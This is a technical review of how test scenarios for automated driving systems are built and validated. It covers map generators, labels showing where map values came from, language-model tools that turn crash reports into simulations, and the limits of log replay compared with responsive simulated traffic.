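$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\kappa_1}{2} l_1 + \kappa_a l_a + \frac{\kappa_2}{2} l_2$$

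Each κ is a curvature, which is 1 divided by the radius, and each l is a length. The subscript a stands for the arc, and 1 and 2 for the transition curves. If the transition curves are each 20 metres long, the arc has to be about 32 metres long for a radius of 100 metres and about 6 metres long for a radius of 50 metres. The program can therefore make the bend sharper or gentler without changing the direction in which the road continues.

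### ControlMap: from a coarse map to lanes

Two systems from 2026 learn from real maps what roads look like. *ControlMap* (Farag, Wäldele and Yao, 2026) starts from a coarse OSM map and adds the lanes with a diffusion model, a neural network that begins with random noise and removes it step by step until a plausible map remains. SLEDGE, an earlier diffusion model, could already generate realistic-looking lanes, but users could not control where the roads went.

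ControlMap leaves the trained SLEDGE model unchanged and adds a second network that reads the OSM roads as a small image. At each step, the system predicts the noise once without the image and once with it, and combines the two predictions:

$$\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{without}} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{with}} - \epsilon_{\text{without}})$$

The result does not depend on the OSM map when w is 0 and follows it closely when w is 1. Values in between allow more variety.

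Farag and colleagues trained the system on HD maps of Las Vegas, Pittsburgh and Singapore. They then generated 3,904 maps of places in Boston, which was not in the training data, and compared them with the real HD maps. The first four measures are distances between statistics of the generated and real maps, so smaller is better. Connectivity and density depend on local details such as short connecting lanes, while reach and convenience describe how well the roads join up over longer distances. For the last two rows, an image-recognition network compared each generated map with the 64 maps in a batch.

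| Measure | SLEDGE, same base model | ControlMap |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity distance | 0.024 | 0.545 |
| Density distance | 2.413 | 2.618 |
| Reach distance | 0.557 | 0.173 |
| Convenience distance | 2.761 | 0.703 |
| Share of generated maps that look realistic | 28.2% | 43.9% |
| Share of real variety covered | 34.7% | 47.1% |
| Correct OSM map among the 3 most similar of 64 | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| Correct real map among the 3 most similar of 64 | 4.9% | 22.4% |

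Chance would give 4.7% in the last two rows. ControlMap scores well above this for the real HD map, but only slightly above it for the OSM map it was supposed to follow. The difference is too large to be chance in a test of this size. It may reflect the measure more than the maps, since an OSM image looks very different from an HD map even when the roads match. Farag and colleagues call both figures indirect.

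The result for connectivity matters more for testing. Real maps of Boston contain small connecting roads and slip lanes that the OSM images lack, so ControlMap leaves them out. Farag and colleagues consider the cleaner roads more realistic, but a car that used one of the missing slip lanes in Boston could not take the same route in the simulation. They have not yet tested whether an ADS can plan a route through the generated lanes.

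Another experiment kept the layout but swapped the city labels of Singapore and Las Vegas, and the lanes changed to the other city's side of the road. Swapping labels is useful for creating variety, but the result also shows that lane detail can come from the label as much as from the place.

### RoadWeaver: from a skeleton to a city

Unlike ControlMap, which needs a coarse map, *RoadWeaver* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) creates the whole road network. A neural network first generates a sparse skeleton of main roads. It was trained on about 58,000 OSM road networks, each covering about 2 by 2 kilometres, from 144 cities. The user can specify how dense the roads are and whether they form a grid, radiate from a centre or look irregular.

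The rest of the process uses written rules. Local roads grow outward from the skeleton, roughly parallel or at right angles to the nearest main roads, until they leave the map, reach a maximum length or meet another road. The software reconnects loose ends and removes isolated fragments. It then assigns lanes to each road, draws their boundaries, connects them at the junctions and repairs faults. The learned part therefore determines the overall layout, but the lane detail comes from rules, as it does in the CommonRoad converter.

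Li and colleagues compared RoadWeaver with RoadGen, with the block-based generator in the MetaDrive simulator, and with HDMapGen, an earlier learned model.

| Measure | MetaDrive | HDMapGen | RoadGen | RoadWeaver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of points with a route between them | 99.3% | 56.2% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Points that are dead ends | 43.0% | 42.9% | 12.8% | 10.7% |
| Points that lie on a loop | 50.5% | 46.5% | 0% | 85.2% |
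| Average gap between lane ends that should meet | 8.17 m | 4.32 m | 4.80 m | 0.24 m |

Each network took 1.4 to 3.5 seconds to generate. Li and colleagues tried 100 networks in their simulator, Tactics2D, without editing them. All 100 loaded, and the route planner found a path in 98.7% of 1,000 attempts.

These results show that the lanes connect, which many earlier generators failed to achieve, but not that the roads are realistic. Li and colleagues count fewer dead ends as better, but a real suburb may have many. A route only requires the right links between lanes, so it would succeed even if every lane were too narrow. An average gap of 24 centimetres may also be too large for a lane-keeping test if the gap is sideways.

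The figure of almost 5 metres for RoadGen's gaps is puzzling, since Yang and colleagues drove simulated cars through its networks without trouble. Gaps that large should have caused problems, so the comparison may partly depend on how Li and colleagues set up or measured the other tools.

### When invented detail looks measured

A sketch with missing lane edges is obviously unfinished, but once software has added them, the drawing doesn't show which edges were surveyed and which are software defaults.

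Even experts can find it hard to tell measured values in a map from standard ones. Among 44,265 lanes at junctions in Berlin, Becker and colleagues found a striking number recorded as 3.5 metres wide. This is the width in the German design rules, so many lanes may really be that wide, but Becker and colleagues suspect that nobody measured some of them and the map stores a standard value instead. If so, a generator that uses this distribution would reproduce the error, and its output would seem to confirm that most lanes follow the rules.

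Decimal places don't show how accurate a measurement is either. MathWorks' *Build RoadRunner Scene with Intersection and Static Objects Using RoadRunner HD Map* recreates a junction in New Jersey with lane widths such as 3.659 and 3.764 metres. These widths are given to the millimetre, but they are estimates made with the measuring tool in Google Earth, according to a comment in the code.

At the T-junction, a wrong lane width could change the outcome. If the simulation has two lanes of 3.5 metres, a van 2 metres wide leaves 5 metres of road, enough for two cars 1.8 metres wide to pass each other. If the real lanes are 2.75 metres wide, only 3.5 metres remain and the cars cannot fit side by side. The oncoming driver might then have to stop behind the van in the real street, while the simulated car drives straight on.

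RoadRunner's built-in checks look for broken lane connections, missing signal links and impossible shapes, according to Saberi and Patil. ASAM's checker tests whether a file follows the OpenDRIVE rules. Neither compares the map with the real road, so finding a wrong lane width takes an independent source, such as the aerial images that Miller and Wu used. Maierhofer and colleagues left automatic checking of converted maps to future work. CARLA's *Generating Maps in RoadRunner* warns that a road layout built in RoadRunner cannot be changed once it is in CARLA, so it is best to check the map before export.

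If measuring the lane width is too expensive, the author can vary the assumed value. Running the 405 concrete scenarios with lane widths of 2.75, 3, 3.25 and 3.5 metres takes 1,620 simulations. If the ego vehicle behaves safely in all of them, the exact width matters less. If it fails only in the narrow lanes, someone should measure the street.

But the author can do this only if the file shows which values are assumptions. A label for the whole file is not enough. CommonRoad's converter records "OpenStreetMaps (OSM)" as the source of a converted map by default, although the lane widths come from the converter's settings. Each important value needs its own label, which might look like this for the T-junction:

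| Detail | Value in the file | Origin | Before using it in a safety claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Course of the main road | Series of points | OSM, with the download date | Compare it with an aerial image |
| Lane width | 3.5 m | Converter default | Measure it or vary it |
| Speed limit | 100 km/h | Converter default for a tertiary road | Look it up |
| Path of the left turn | Curve | Calculated by the converter | Compare it with recorded turns |
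| Height | 0 m | Missing from the source | Check for a slope that could hide a car |

A measured value also needs a date and a coordinate system. Breggion and colleagues point out that the European system they used moves with the continent, while satellite positioning often uses a global one. The two drift apart by about 2.5 centimetres a year, or 25 centimetres in a decade. If an engineer places a newly recorded drive on an old map without correcting for this, the car will appear to drive off-centre.

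RoadRunner's HD map format lets users attach their own metadata to each lane, so it could hold such labels, though the author would still have to make sure that they survive export to other formats. Labels are most important for a system like ControlMap, which puts invented lanes on the layout of a real place, because a generated junction in Boston could be mistaken for a surveyed one. That mistake is unlikely with a RoadWeaver city, which matches no real place.

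## Can written descriptions be turned into detailed scenarios automatically?

Map tools can supply the road, but someone still has to describe what the traffic does on it. Several research groups now use a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, for part of this work. The input can be a sentence or two written by a person or taken from a crash report, such as "a car turning left has to give way to an oncoming car hidden by a parked van". The model turns the text into a structured scenario, and an ordinary program places it on a map and runs it in a simulator.

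### From a sentence to a simulation

Cai, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Text2Scenario*, built a system of this kind for the CARLA simulator. Their language model fills in a form instead of writing simulator code. The form has 17 entries about the road, signs and markings, temporary changes, other road users, weather and the ego vehicle. The model mostly picks from lists of options such as "T-junction", "truck" or "turn left".

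The model receives these lists, two completed forms as examples, and a demonstration of how to reason through a description phrase by phrase. The demonstration helps the model with details that a phrase only implies. For example, given "unprotected left turn", a model may choose "decelerate" for the turning car when the correct entry is "yield".

The model then checks the form against the original text and the lists, because a single different word can stop the next program from finding a match ("straight forward" has to become "go forward"). To reduce the effect of randomness, the system also has the model work through the description ten times and keeps the most common answer.

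A program then assembles an OpenSCENARIO file from hand-written code fragments. It starts with the weather and the road, which limit everything else, then adds the ego vehicle and the other traffic. It builds overtaking, for example, from simpler actions: change lanes, accelerate, change lanes again and continue. Routes come from a random search of the roads in CARLA's ready-made towns, so one description can run in several places. Cai and colleagues turned 92 descriptions into 368 scenarios this way.

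The tool therefore never draws a lane. For the left turn, it could find an existing T-junction, but Cai and colleagues' example options do not include the sharpness of a bend or a vehicle that hides another. The model may invent an option, but the library may have no code for it, which is a typical reason that a file fails to load.

### Fast, but how accurate?

Four test engineers built scenarios by hand for comparison and took more than 600 seconds each on average, including debugging. Text2Scenario took less than 200 seconds with every model, averaging about 15 seconds with GPT-3.5, 55 with GPT-4 and 130 with Yi-34B-Chat.

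The engineers could keep revising until their scenarios worked, and nearly all of the scenarios did. Text2Scenario could not test a file and try again. With GPT-4, 87.31% of its scenarios ran. The overall accuracy scores that Cai and colleagues report imply about 67% for GPT-3.5 and just over 80% for Yi. GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 even after accounting for failures, taking roughly 22 seconds for each scenario that ran, compared with 63.

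A scenario that runs may still be the wrong one. GPT-3.5 filled in only 80.4% of the form's entries correctly, compared with 92.3% for GPT-4. Cai and colleagues multiply this score by the share that ran, which gives GPT-4 an overall accuracy of 80.3%. But its errors are concentrated in the traffic:

| Entry in the form | Correct with GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 100% |
| Number of lanes | 98% |
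| Type of other road user | 98% |
| Position of other road user | 83% |
| Lane changes by other road user | 77% |
| Yielding, accelerating or braking by other road user | 74% |

The share of scenarios that were entirely correct is lower than 80.3%. It cannot exceed 74%, because 26% of the forms had the last entry in the table wrong. If errors in the 17 entries were independent, about 22% of the forms would have no mistakes. The true share is probably higher, since a confusing description is likely to cause several errors.

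Fifteen students who watched videos of 23 scenarios judged them much more favorably, with average scores of 0.97 out of 1 for matching the text and 0.95 for plausible driving. Some wrong entries may hardly affect what happens, but viewers may also miss mistakes that comparing the entries would catch.

Scores are lower for harder descriptions. In *Chat2Scenic*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected 123 descriptions, many from United Nations vehicle regulations and the US road safety agency NHTSA. Their system writes Scenic code piece by piece, starting with the road and the ego vehicle. For each new piece, the model is given the code written so far, which helps the pieces fit together.

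With Gemini 3 Flash, 76.42% of the scenarios ran, after an average of 222 seconds each. A human evaluator scored how well the layers of those scenarios matched the text. The road scored 90.65%, but objects, including moving traffic, scored 58.16%. Multiplying the average score by the share that ran gives an overall accuracy of 58.17%. Two earlier systems, ChatScene and NL2Scenic, reached about 11% on the same descriptions with the same model. When Gao and colleagues removed the examples and other guidance from their system, none of the scenarios ran.

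GPT-4 is several generations old, so current models would probably produce fewer files that fail to run. But they could still turn an ambiguous sentence into a scenario the writer didn't intend.

Some systems also take the road from a real place. Given a request such as "Munich intersection with light traffic", PlannerForge can download the map from OpenStreetMap and simulate traffic on it. Gao and colleagues report that 193 of 200 requests produced a scenario that ran, compared with 144 for Scenario Factory 2.0. The output contained 92% to 96% of the requested cities, roads and vehicles. However, a traffic simulator determines how the cars interact, so a request for light traffic does not guarantee that a car will be hidden from view at a dangerous moment.

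### Rebuilding crashes from reports

A crash report is harder to turn into a scenario than a sentence is, because it describes a specific real event and usually omits much of what a simulator needs. Safa, Jiang and Zheng (2026), in *An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL*, gave GPT-4o mini the written summary and sketch of each crash, together with the relevant Californian traffic rules. The model drafted a structured description, then compared each entry with the report and corrected anything the report did not support.

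A program put these entries into a Scenic template that covers straight roads, curves, crossroads and T-junctions. It filled gaps with default values. For example, a car with no reported speed drives at 10 metres per second, and one with no reported direction comes from the opposite direction, which the researchers consider riskiest. The program could then vary the speeds and distances to produce 2,000 versions of a crash.

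Safa and colleagues compared the structured descriptions of 50 crashes with descriptions written by hand. The environment and road were correct in every case, and the scores for the road users and the traffic rules they broke were 97% to 98%. These results are better than Text2Scenario's, but the descriptions contain little detail. For example, "straight, two lanes" can be correct without giving the lane width or the exact course of the road.

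Two assessors then rated 20 reconstructed samples as "match", "mostly match", "partially match" or "no match". In one of the straight-road groups and one of the crossroads groups, more than 80% of ratings were "match". At T-junctions, "match" and "mostly match" together made up nearly 90% of ratings. The researchers chose samples they considered representative, and the result for any one road type depends on very few crashes. They stress the importance of agreement between assessors but do not give a statistic for it.

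The simulated road can also differ from the crash site despite a good rating. The program sets every crash at a crossroads or T-junction in the same CARLA town, so a bend just beyond the real junction would be left out.

### TRACE and its repair loop

*TRACE* (Salsabil and Elbaum, 2026) recreates a crash on a map of the roads where it happened. The program reads the coordinates, type of collision, speeds, points of impact and directions of travel from an NHTSA report. It downloads the surrounding roads from OSM and converts them to OpenDRIVE. It then merges separate lanes into wider roads, because drivers in many crashes cross solid lines or drive against the traffic, which CARLA would otherwise prevent. It checks the map by comparing the distances between five points before and after the conversion.

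The reports do not contain the vehicles' starting positions, so the program has a language model estimate them. The model works backwards from the crash, using the reported speeds, angles and sequence of events, and has to place each car on one of the nearby roads.

Geometric checks then test whether each car is on the road and faces the way the report describes. If a check fails, for example because a car is in a field, the program sends the error back to the model and requests another estimate, up to a fixed number of attempts. This is more reliable than having the model check its own answer, because the geometric checks are independent of the model.

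The program next drives both cars to the crash site in CARLA and accepts the result only if it meets three conditions:

- The cars collide within 5 metres of the reported place.
- Each point of impact is within two hours of the reported one on a clock face, where 12 is the front of the car.
- Each car turns left, turns right or goes straight, as reported.

Of 100 randomly chosen reports, 65 produced a usable map. The other 35 were excluded, 17 because the road had bridges, tunnels or similar features that the converter flattens, 10 because information was missing, and 8 because the reported location was inconsistent. In 13 of the 65 usable cases the cars did not collide, which left 52 crashes. Eight of these happened at T-junctions.

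Passing these checks shows that a starting position is possible, but not that it is correct. Suppose a car hit another at 50 km/h. Three seconds before the crash, it was 42 metres away if it held that speed throughout, or 50 metres away if it braked steadily from 70 km/h. Both versions could pass every check, but an ADS in the other car would have different amounts of time and space to react.

The limits are also generous. The allowed difference of two hours on a clock face is 60 degrees, so an impact reported at the front of a car could occur well towards the side. Salsabil and Elbaum allow this because reports may omit a last-second swerve. Some lane widths in one of their maps are probably the converter's default values, although they describe the widths as accurate.

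### Ten minutes or several hours?

An earlier system used video instead of text. *From Dashcam Videos to Driving Simulations* (2024) used GPT-4o to turn recordings of crashes into Scenic scripts, after showing it 20 pairs of simulated videos and scripts. It also had a repair loop. A second set of instructions made the model estimate how likely each of ten features was to appear in the original video and in the simulation. The script passed if the two estimates for every feature i were close enough:

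$$|C_{\text{real},i} - C_{\text{sim},i}| \le \tau_i$$

The limit τᵢ was 0.2 for driving behaviour and 0.3 for the weather and type of road, which the researchers considered less important. If the simulation lacked an overtaking car, for example, the system prompted the model to add one. Unlike TRACE's geometric checks, this comparison relied on the same underlying model for both the original video and the simulation, so a car that GPT-4o failed to detect in the video could be missing from the simulation without being flagged.

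The system converted 32 of 50 randomly chosen crash videos without human help, taking 1.5 minutes each on average. The other 18 failed, for instance because the model used a word that Scenic did not recognise. The researchers say a person could fix such errors in minutes, and they estimate that writing a similar scenario by hand would take several hours.

That is many times longer than the ten minutes or so that Text2Scenario's engineers needed. Part of the difference is that the engineers started from short descriptions of what happened, while somebody reconstructing a crash from a video has to work out who moved where, write the behaviour and adjust the timing until the cars collide. The engineers may also have reused code, since a simple cut-in took 258 lines of OpenSCENARIO in the example from Lou and colleagues, and writing that many in ten minutes would leave less than three seconds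 per line.

The evidence for the two figures also differs. Cai and colleagues timed four people, whereas "several hours" is an estimate. The dashcam researchers planned to time experts in a later study. Until somebody times people on both tasks, ten minutes is the better figure for a routine scenario, and the time saved on a complicated crash remains unknown.

### The work moves from editing to checking

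Authors no longer have to write much detail to get a scenario that runs, because software can fill in the rest. This weakens the argument that editing time keeps authors at a high level of abstraction, since they can now write an abstract description and still get a detailed scenario. But someone has to check whether the software chose the right details.

In *Txt2Sce*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025) used the language model DeepSeek to turn Californian reports of crashes involving automated vehicles into OpenSCENARIO files. The model got the number and type of road users right about 97% of the time, but scored 87.8% for their positions and 90.2% for their sequences of actions. Three of the researchers reviewed the answers independently, discussed disagreements and corrected the errors by hand. After that, all 33 files ran and 31 matched their reports. The other two had the wrong timing.

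Other studies also relied on people, although they mostly used them to evaluate a system and not as a routine step in making scenarios.

| Study | What the system produced | What people checked |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 87% of 368 scenarios ran | 15 students rated 23 videos |
| Gao and colleagues (Chat2Scenic) | 76% of 123 scenarios ran | An evaluator scored the layers of those that ran |
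| Safa and colleagues | Structured descriptions of 50 crashes | Two assessors rated 20 samples |
| Salsabil and Elbaum | 52 crashes from 100 reports | The researchers curated the collection by hand |
| Ji and colleagues | 33 files that ran after corrections | Three researchers reviewed every file |

Neither these studies nor the dashcam study report how long the checking took. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), a survey, finds that researchers frequently use human evaluation, particularly visual inspection, to judge generated scenarios, so the missing figure matters for many other systems too.

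A rough calculation shows how much time is available for checking. Suppose writing a scenario by hand takes h seconds and generating one takes g. The author spends c seconds checking each generated scenario, accepts a share p of them and writes the rest by hand. Generating scenarios saves time if:

$$c < p\,h - g$$

By Text2Scenario's figures, writing a scenario by hand takes about 10 minutes and generating one takes 55 seconds. If 74% of the generated scenarios are acceptable, generation saves time as long as checking each one takes less than about 6.5 minutes. If only 20% are acceptable, the limit falls to about a minute. Correcting a faulty scenario is often quicker than starting again, which would leave more time for checking. If a crash really takes three hours to write by hand, even an hour of checking could be worthwhile.

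To check that the van in the T-junction scenario hides the oncoming car, the author has to look from the ego vehicle's position as the turn begins, because both vehicles could look correctly placed from above even if the van did not block the view. A program could test whether a straight line between the two cars passes through the van, but only if somebody has specified that the van should block the view. RoadLogic similarly compares each simulation with a formal description, which an author has to write precisely.

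Once a scenario file has been checked, it can be varied to make many tests. Ji and colleagues changed the weather, vehicles, speeds and other details of their 33 corrected files to make 4,373 new ones, about 130 for each original, without rereading a crash report for each variation. But a variation of a correct file can still be wrong. For example, changing the van's size or position could open up the view that it was meant to block.

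Better editing tools can also make mistakes easier to spot and correct. In *Bridging Simulation and Usability*, Abouelazm, Mahmoud and colleagues (2025) present an editor for CARLA in which the user places vehicles by clicking on a map, then watches the simulation from above in the same window. No language model has to guess the positions, although the editor offers only places and routes that its software identifies as valid. They do not compare its speed with that of text-driven tools.

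PlannerForge lets users correct a scenario in words, for example by asking it to add a vehicle or make a driver more aggressive. Gao and colleagues report that at least 94% of its edits were physically valid, compared with 31% for an earlier system. A physically valid edit gives a car a path it can follow, but that may not be the path the user wanted, so the edited scenario needs checking too.

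## Does a recorded scenario remain valid when the tested vehicle drives differently?

Suppose an engineer has a recording of a left turn at the T-junction and wants to see how a new ADS would handle it. The simplest method is log replay, in which the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the ego vehicle does. If the ADS brakes earlier or later than the recorded driver, the other cars still react to what that driver did. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan dataset and simulator, warns that the simulation then quickly diverges from what would really happen.

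### A difference of one second

Two cars are driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 20 metres apart. In the recording, the driver in front brakes at 5 m/s² until the car stops. The driver behind starts braking one second later, at the same rate. The gap once both cars have stopped is:

$$g_{\text{end}} = g_0 + v\,(t_e - t_f) + \frac{v^2}{2a_e} - \frac{v^2}{2a_f}$$

Here g₀ is the initial gap and v the initial speed. The front car starts braking at time tₑ with deceleration aₑ, and the following car at time t_f with deceleration a_f. A negative result means the cars collide. In the recording, the gap is 20 + 15 × (0 − 1) = 5 metres.

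Now an ADS takes over the front car. The table compares log replay with a simulated following driver who always brakes at 5 m/s², one second after the front car brakes.

| What the ADS does | Log replay | Following driver responds |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes as in the recording | Stops 5 m behind | Stops 5 m behind |
| Brakes one second earlier, at 5 m/s² | Hits the ego vehicle at 36 km/h | Stops 5 m behind |
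| Brakes one second later, at 9 m/s² | Stops 10 m behind | Hits the ego vehicle at 25 km/h |

If the ego vehicle brakes early, the replay produces a false collision, because the replayed car keeps going for two seconds after the ego vehicle starts to slow down. If the ego vehicle brakes late and hard, the replay hides a real danger, because the replayed car starts to slow at the same moment, without any reaction delay. A real driver would have to brake at more than 6.4 m/s² to avoid a crash.

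Scoring rules can remove many false collisions. Under the rules in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), which follow nuPlan's, the ego vehicle is usually not at fault if another car hits it from behind. But the ADS would also be judged not at fault for the real collision in the last row, even though its late braking helped cause it.

Published tests show both kinds of error. *LitSim* (2024) replays an unprotected left turn in which the cars collide even though the ego vehicle slows down. They don't collide when software controls the other car and makes it give way. In *SimNet*, Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021) tested a planner that had learned from human driving. They counted 60 rear collisions in log replay, but only 2 when a neural network controlled the surrounding traffic. Cases where the planner was too passive rose from 32 to 124. The planner had learned to rely on the movement of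 other cars as a cue, a fault that is hard to see when those cars always move as recorded.

A replayed merge can hide a similar fault. If a driver made room for the recording car, the gap opens again in every replay. Yadav and Meisen (2026) point out in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* that an ADS can wait for this guaranteed gap without negotiating for space.

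### ReactSim-Bench

The alternative is responsive traffic, in which software computes at each step how the other road users react. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) evaluated how well such software performs when the tested vehicle departs from the recording.

They selected nuPlan recordings with other vehicles nearby and ran a planner 16 times on each, without route instructions and with extra randomness, to get different drives. Software discarded drives that were too similar to the recording, left the road, were physically impossible or hardly affected other vehicles. It also discarded drives in which the ego vehicle ran into a stationary or slow vehicle. People then checked the remaining drives and kept at most one per recording.

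This produced 2,636 scenarios, each with eight seconds of simulated driving. In 937 of them, the ego vehicle follows roughly the recorded path but with different timing. In 900 it moves sideways, for example into another lane, and in 799 it heads in a different direction. The ego vehicle's new path is fixed in advance, so the benchmark tests only the surrounding traffic.

With log replay, the ego vehicle collided with at least one other road user in 83.46% of the scenarios. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose drives that conflict with the recorded traffic, so this is not the failure rate to expect in ordinary testing. The comparison with six learned traffic models is more informative. The first two columns give the number of vehicles per scenario that caused a collision with the ego vehicle, or that came within half a second of hitting it at their current speeds. In the last two columns,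 the traffic model also controls the ego vehicle, as in earlier benchmarks of realism.

| Traffic | Collisions, ego departs from log | Risky gaps, ego departs from log | Collisions, model controls ego | Average distance from log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | 0.98 | 1.54 | – | – |
| CTG | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.253 | 1.94 m |
| VBD | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.082 | 1.16 m |
| MTR | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.078 | 2.55 m |
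| SMART | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.013 | 0.80 m |
| CATK | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.010 | 0.80 m |
| TrajTok | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.010 | 0.83 m |

All six models reduced collisions, most by more than three quarters. But imitating the log closely did not guarantee good reactions. CTG stayed closer to the recorded movements than MTR did, yet it caused about four times as many collisions when the ego vehicle drove differently from the log.

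CATK's collisions rose about fifteenfold between the two kinds of test. Part of the increase came from the more difficult drives. A model that controls every car can also coordinate them to avoid each other, which it can't do when an ADS controls one of them. The models also learned from recordings, so when the ego vehicle departs from its recorded drive, it creates situations unlike those in the training data. In one example, the ego vehicle joins a main road earlier than in the log. Under CTG, the car behind stays close to its recorded path and hits the ego vehicle. Under CATK, that car brakes too little, and under TrajTok, it slows down in time.

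A simulated response can avoid a collision and still be unrealistic. SMART and CATK exceeded the benchmark's limit of 6 m/s² for acceleration or braking in about 10% of the time steps. In the braking example, a simulated driver who braked harder than that could avoid a crash that a real driver might not. The benchmark also does not measure whether people would react as the simulated drivers do. A model that made every car give way too readily could score well on collisions and still make an ADS look safer than it is.

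### The traffic model affects the result

Older simulators often use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the distance and relative speed of the car ahead. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with a learned model for the vehicles most likely to interact with the tested vehicle, while the rest repeated their recorded movements.

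The recorded human drive itself scored 75.86 out of 100 among IDM cars and 94.25 among cars driven by a learned model, although the ego vehicle followed the same path in both tests. IDM cars react mainly to the car ahead, so at a junction they can drive into the path of a car coming from the side.

The choice of traffic also changed which planner scored higher. On difficult scenarios with IDM traffic, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed scored 75.19 and the learned planner PlanTF scored 60.34. With learned traffic, PDM-Closed fell to 67.33 and PlanTF rose to 73.41. Peng and colleagues consider the comparison with learned traffic fairer, and the human drive's score supports their view. But a traffic model trained on human driving may favour planners that also imitate human driving, and that similarity could partly explain the new ranking.

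Learned traffic has another weakness for safety testing. *Controllable Risk Scenario Generation from Human Crash Data for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual training data contain very few crashes. A model may therefore reproduce ordinary driving well but rarely produce the mistakes that an ADS needs to handle.

### Images from places the camera never went

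An ADS that uses cameras also needs new images when it leaves the recorded path. Reconstruction methods such as Gaussian splatting can produce them, but image quality drops as the simulated camera moves away from the original route.

Che, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction*, used recordings of city streets to measure how image quality changes as the camera moves away from the recorded route. Their measure was the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, with lower scores being better. Ordinary Gaussian splatting scored 82.6 one metre to the side of the route, 169.7 at three metres and 231.7 at five. Their own method, which uses a generative model to repair the scene, scored 60.7, 88.0 and 114.2. A lane change moves the camera about 3.5 metres, so even an ordinary manoeuvre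 can make the images noticeably worse. The repaired scenes still lack reliable detail on surfaces that the cameras barely saw.

Nearby vehicles are a particular problem because the recording may show only one side of them. In *RECAST*, Zhao, Liao and colleagues (2026) generate a complete 3D vehicle from a single image. They adapted TRELLIS, an existing model that turns images into 3D objects, using photographs of real vehicles from all sides. They then trained it further on images with blur, fog and missing parts, like those in driving logs. RECAST uses the recorded laser points to match the generated vehicle's size and position to the original, and places it in the reconstructed street.

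The researchers tested a camera-based planner in nine scenes from Waymo's recordings. They removed all moving road users except one vehicle, which cut in, approached from the opposite direction or stood facing the ego vehicle. Each of these three cases had two settings, making 54 runs of 16 seconds. Twelve runs (22%) were collision-free with the original reconstruction, compared with 34 (63%) with RECAST.

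The street, the planner and the vehicle's prescribed movement were the same in both sets of runs, so the vehicle's appearance explains the difference. An engineer who saw only the first set could have blamed the planner for crashes caused by a badly rendered car. TRELLIS without the adaptation already achieved 33 collision-free runs, so nearly all the improvement in that number came from having a complete vehicle. Fewer collisions do not prove that the planner behaved as it would with the real car, because nobody drove the same encounters on a road.

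RECAST improves the ego vehicle's sensor input but not the behavior of other drivers. The ego vehicle follows a prescribed path in these tests, so a test in which it should give way would also need traffic that responds to it.

### Authored traffic responds in the ways its author planned

In an authored scenario, a trigger can make the other car's behaviour depend on the ego vehicle's. Starting the oncoming car when the ego vehicle is 60 metres from the T-junction makes the two more likely to meet even if the ADS approaches slowly. But if the ADS stops 70 metres away, the oncoming car never starts and the encounter is not tested. If the ego vehicle stops halfway through its turn, the oncoming car will hit it unless the author has included a braking rule.

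More elaborate rules can handle more cases. *A Driver-Vehicle Model for ADS Scenario-Based Testing* (Queiroz, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) uses behaviour trees, which arrange conditions and manoeuvres in a branching structure. In its cut-in example, a car drives normally for four seconds, then waits until it is about 5 metres ahead of the ego vehicle in the next lane. It then changes lanes, aiming to finish 5 metres ahead and 3 m/s slower. A planner recalculates the car's path as the ego vehicle moves.

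They applied the method to 18 types of vehicle conflict from an NHTSA list. Fourteen, including lane changes and crossing paths, needed the other vehicle to adapt its path or speed to the ego vehicle. The remaining four worked with prescribed trajectories, sometimes with a trigger to start or select one. The count depends on how the researchers interpreted each description, but it suggests that fixed movements are inadequate for most types of conflict between vehicles.

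To check realism, Queiroz and colleagues replaced individual cars with simulated ones in 100 recorded situations at a Canadian junction. The simulated cars were 4.27 metres from the real ones on average, and 1.24 metres after the researchers adjusted the model using each real car's trajectory. The smaller error is therefore evidence that the model can fit known driving, but not that it can predict a new driver. The model could not reproduce the behaviour of one driver who accelerated hard at a green light and then slowed for no apparent reason. A developer could add a rule for such behaviour, but someone would have to think of it first.

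### When is log replay good enough?

Log replay works when the ego vehicle stays close to its recorded path, or when the other road users would not have reacted to the deviation. Waymo uses recordings in two kinds of simulation, according to *Industry Best Practices in Robotics Software Engineering* (2022). Some tests check the software's response at a single recorded moment, while others start from a recorded moment and continue with simulated data.

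| Test | Is log replay enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the van in a recorded image | Yes | The ego vehicle's actions cannot change the image |
| Following a car that brakes | Usually | The driver in front has little reason to react to the car behind |
| Braking with a car close behind | No | The following driver would respond |
| Merging or changing lanes | No | Other drivers may make room or refuse to |
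| Turning left across traffic | Only if the oncoming driver has no time to react | Otherwise the driver may slow down |

Replay also has the advantage of being repeatable. Yadav and Meisen train their system with responsive traffic but test it with log replay, so errors in the traffic model do not affect the score. However, *Autonomy 2.0* (2021) argues that replay prevents fair comparisons, because it may produce a false rear-end collision for a more cautious version of the software. Both arguments have merit, so a developer comparing two versions should check how far each departs from the log. In the braking example, starting one second early puts the ego vehicle 2.5 metres behind its recorded position after one second, 7.5 metres after two and 15 metres by the time both versions have stopped.

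Some tests combine the two approaches. *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds a hidden pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle to replayed traffic and controls when it comes into view. This method produced 13,572 valid tests with hidden vehicles from 33,648 recordings, while replaying the recorded road users produced only three suitable conflicts. At the T-junction, a similar method could vary how long the ego vehicle has to react after the oncoming car emerges from behind the van.

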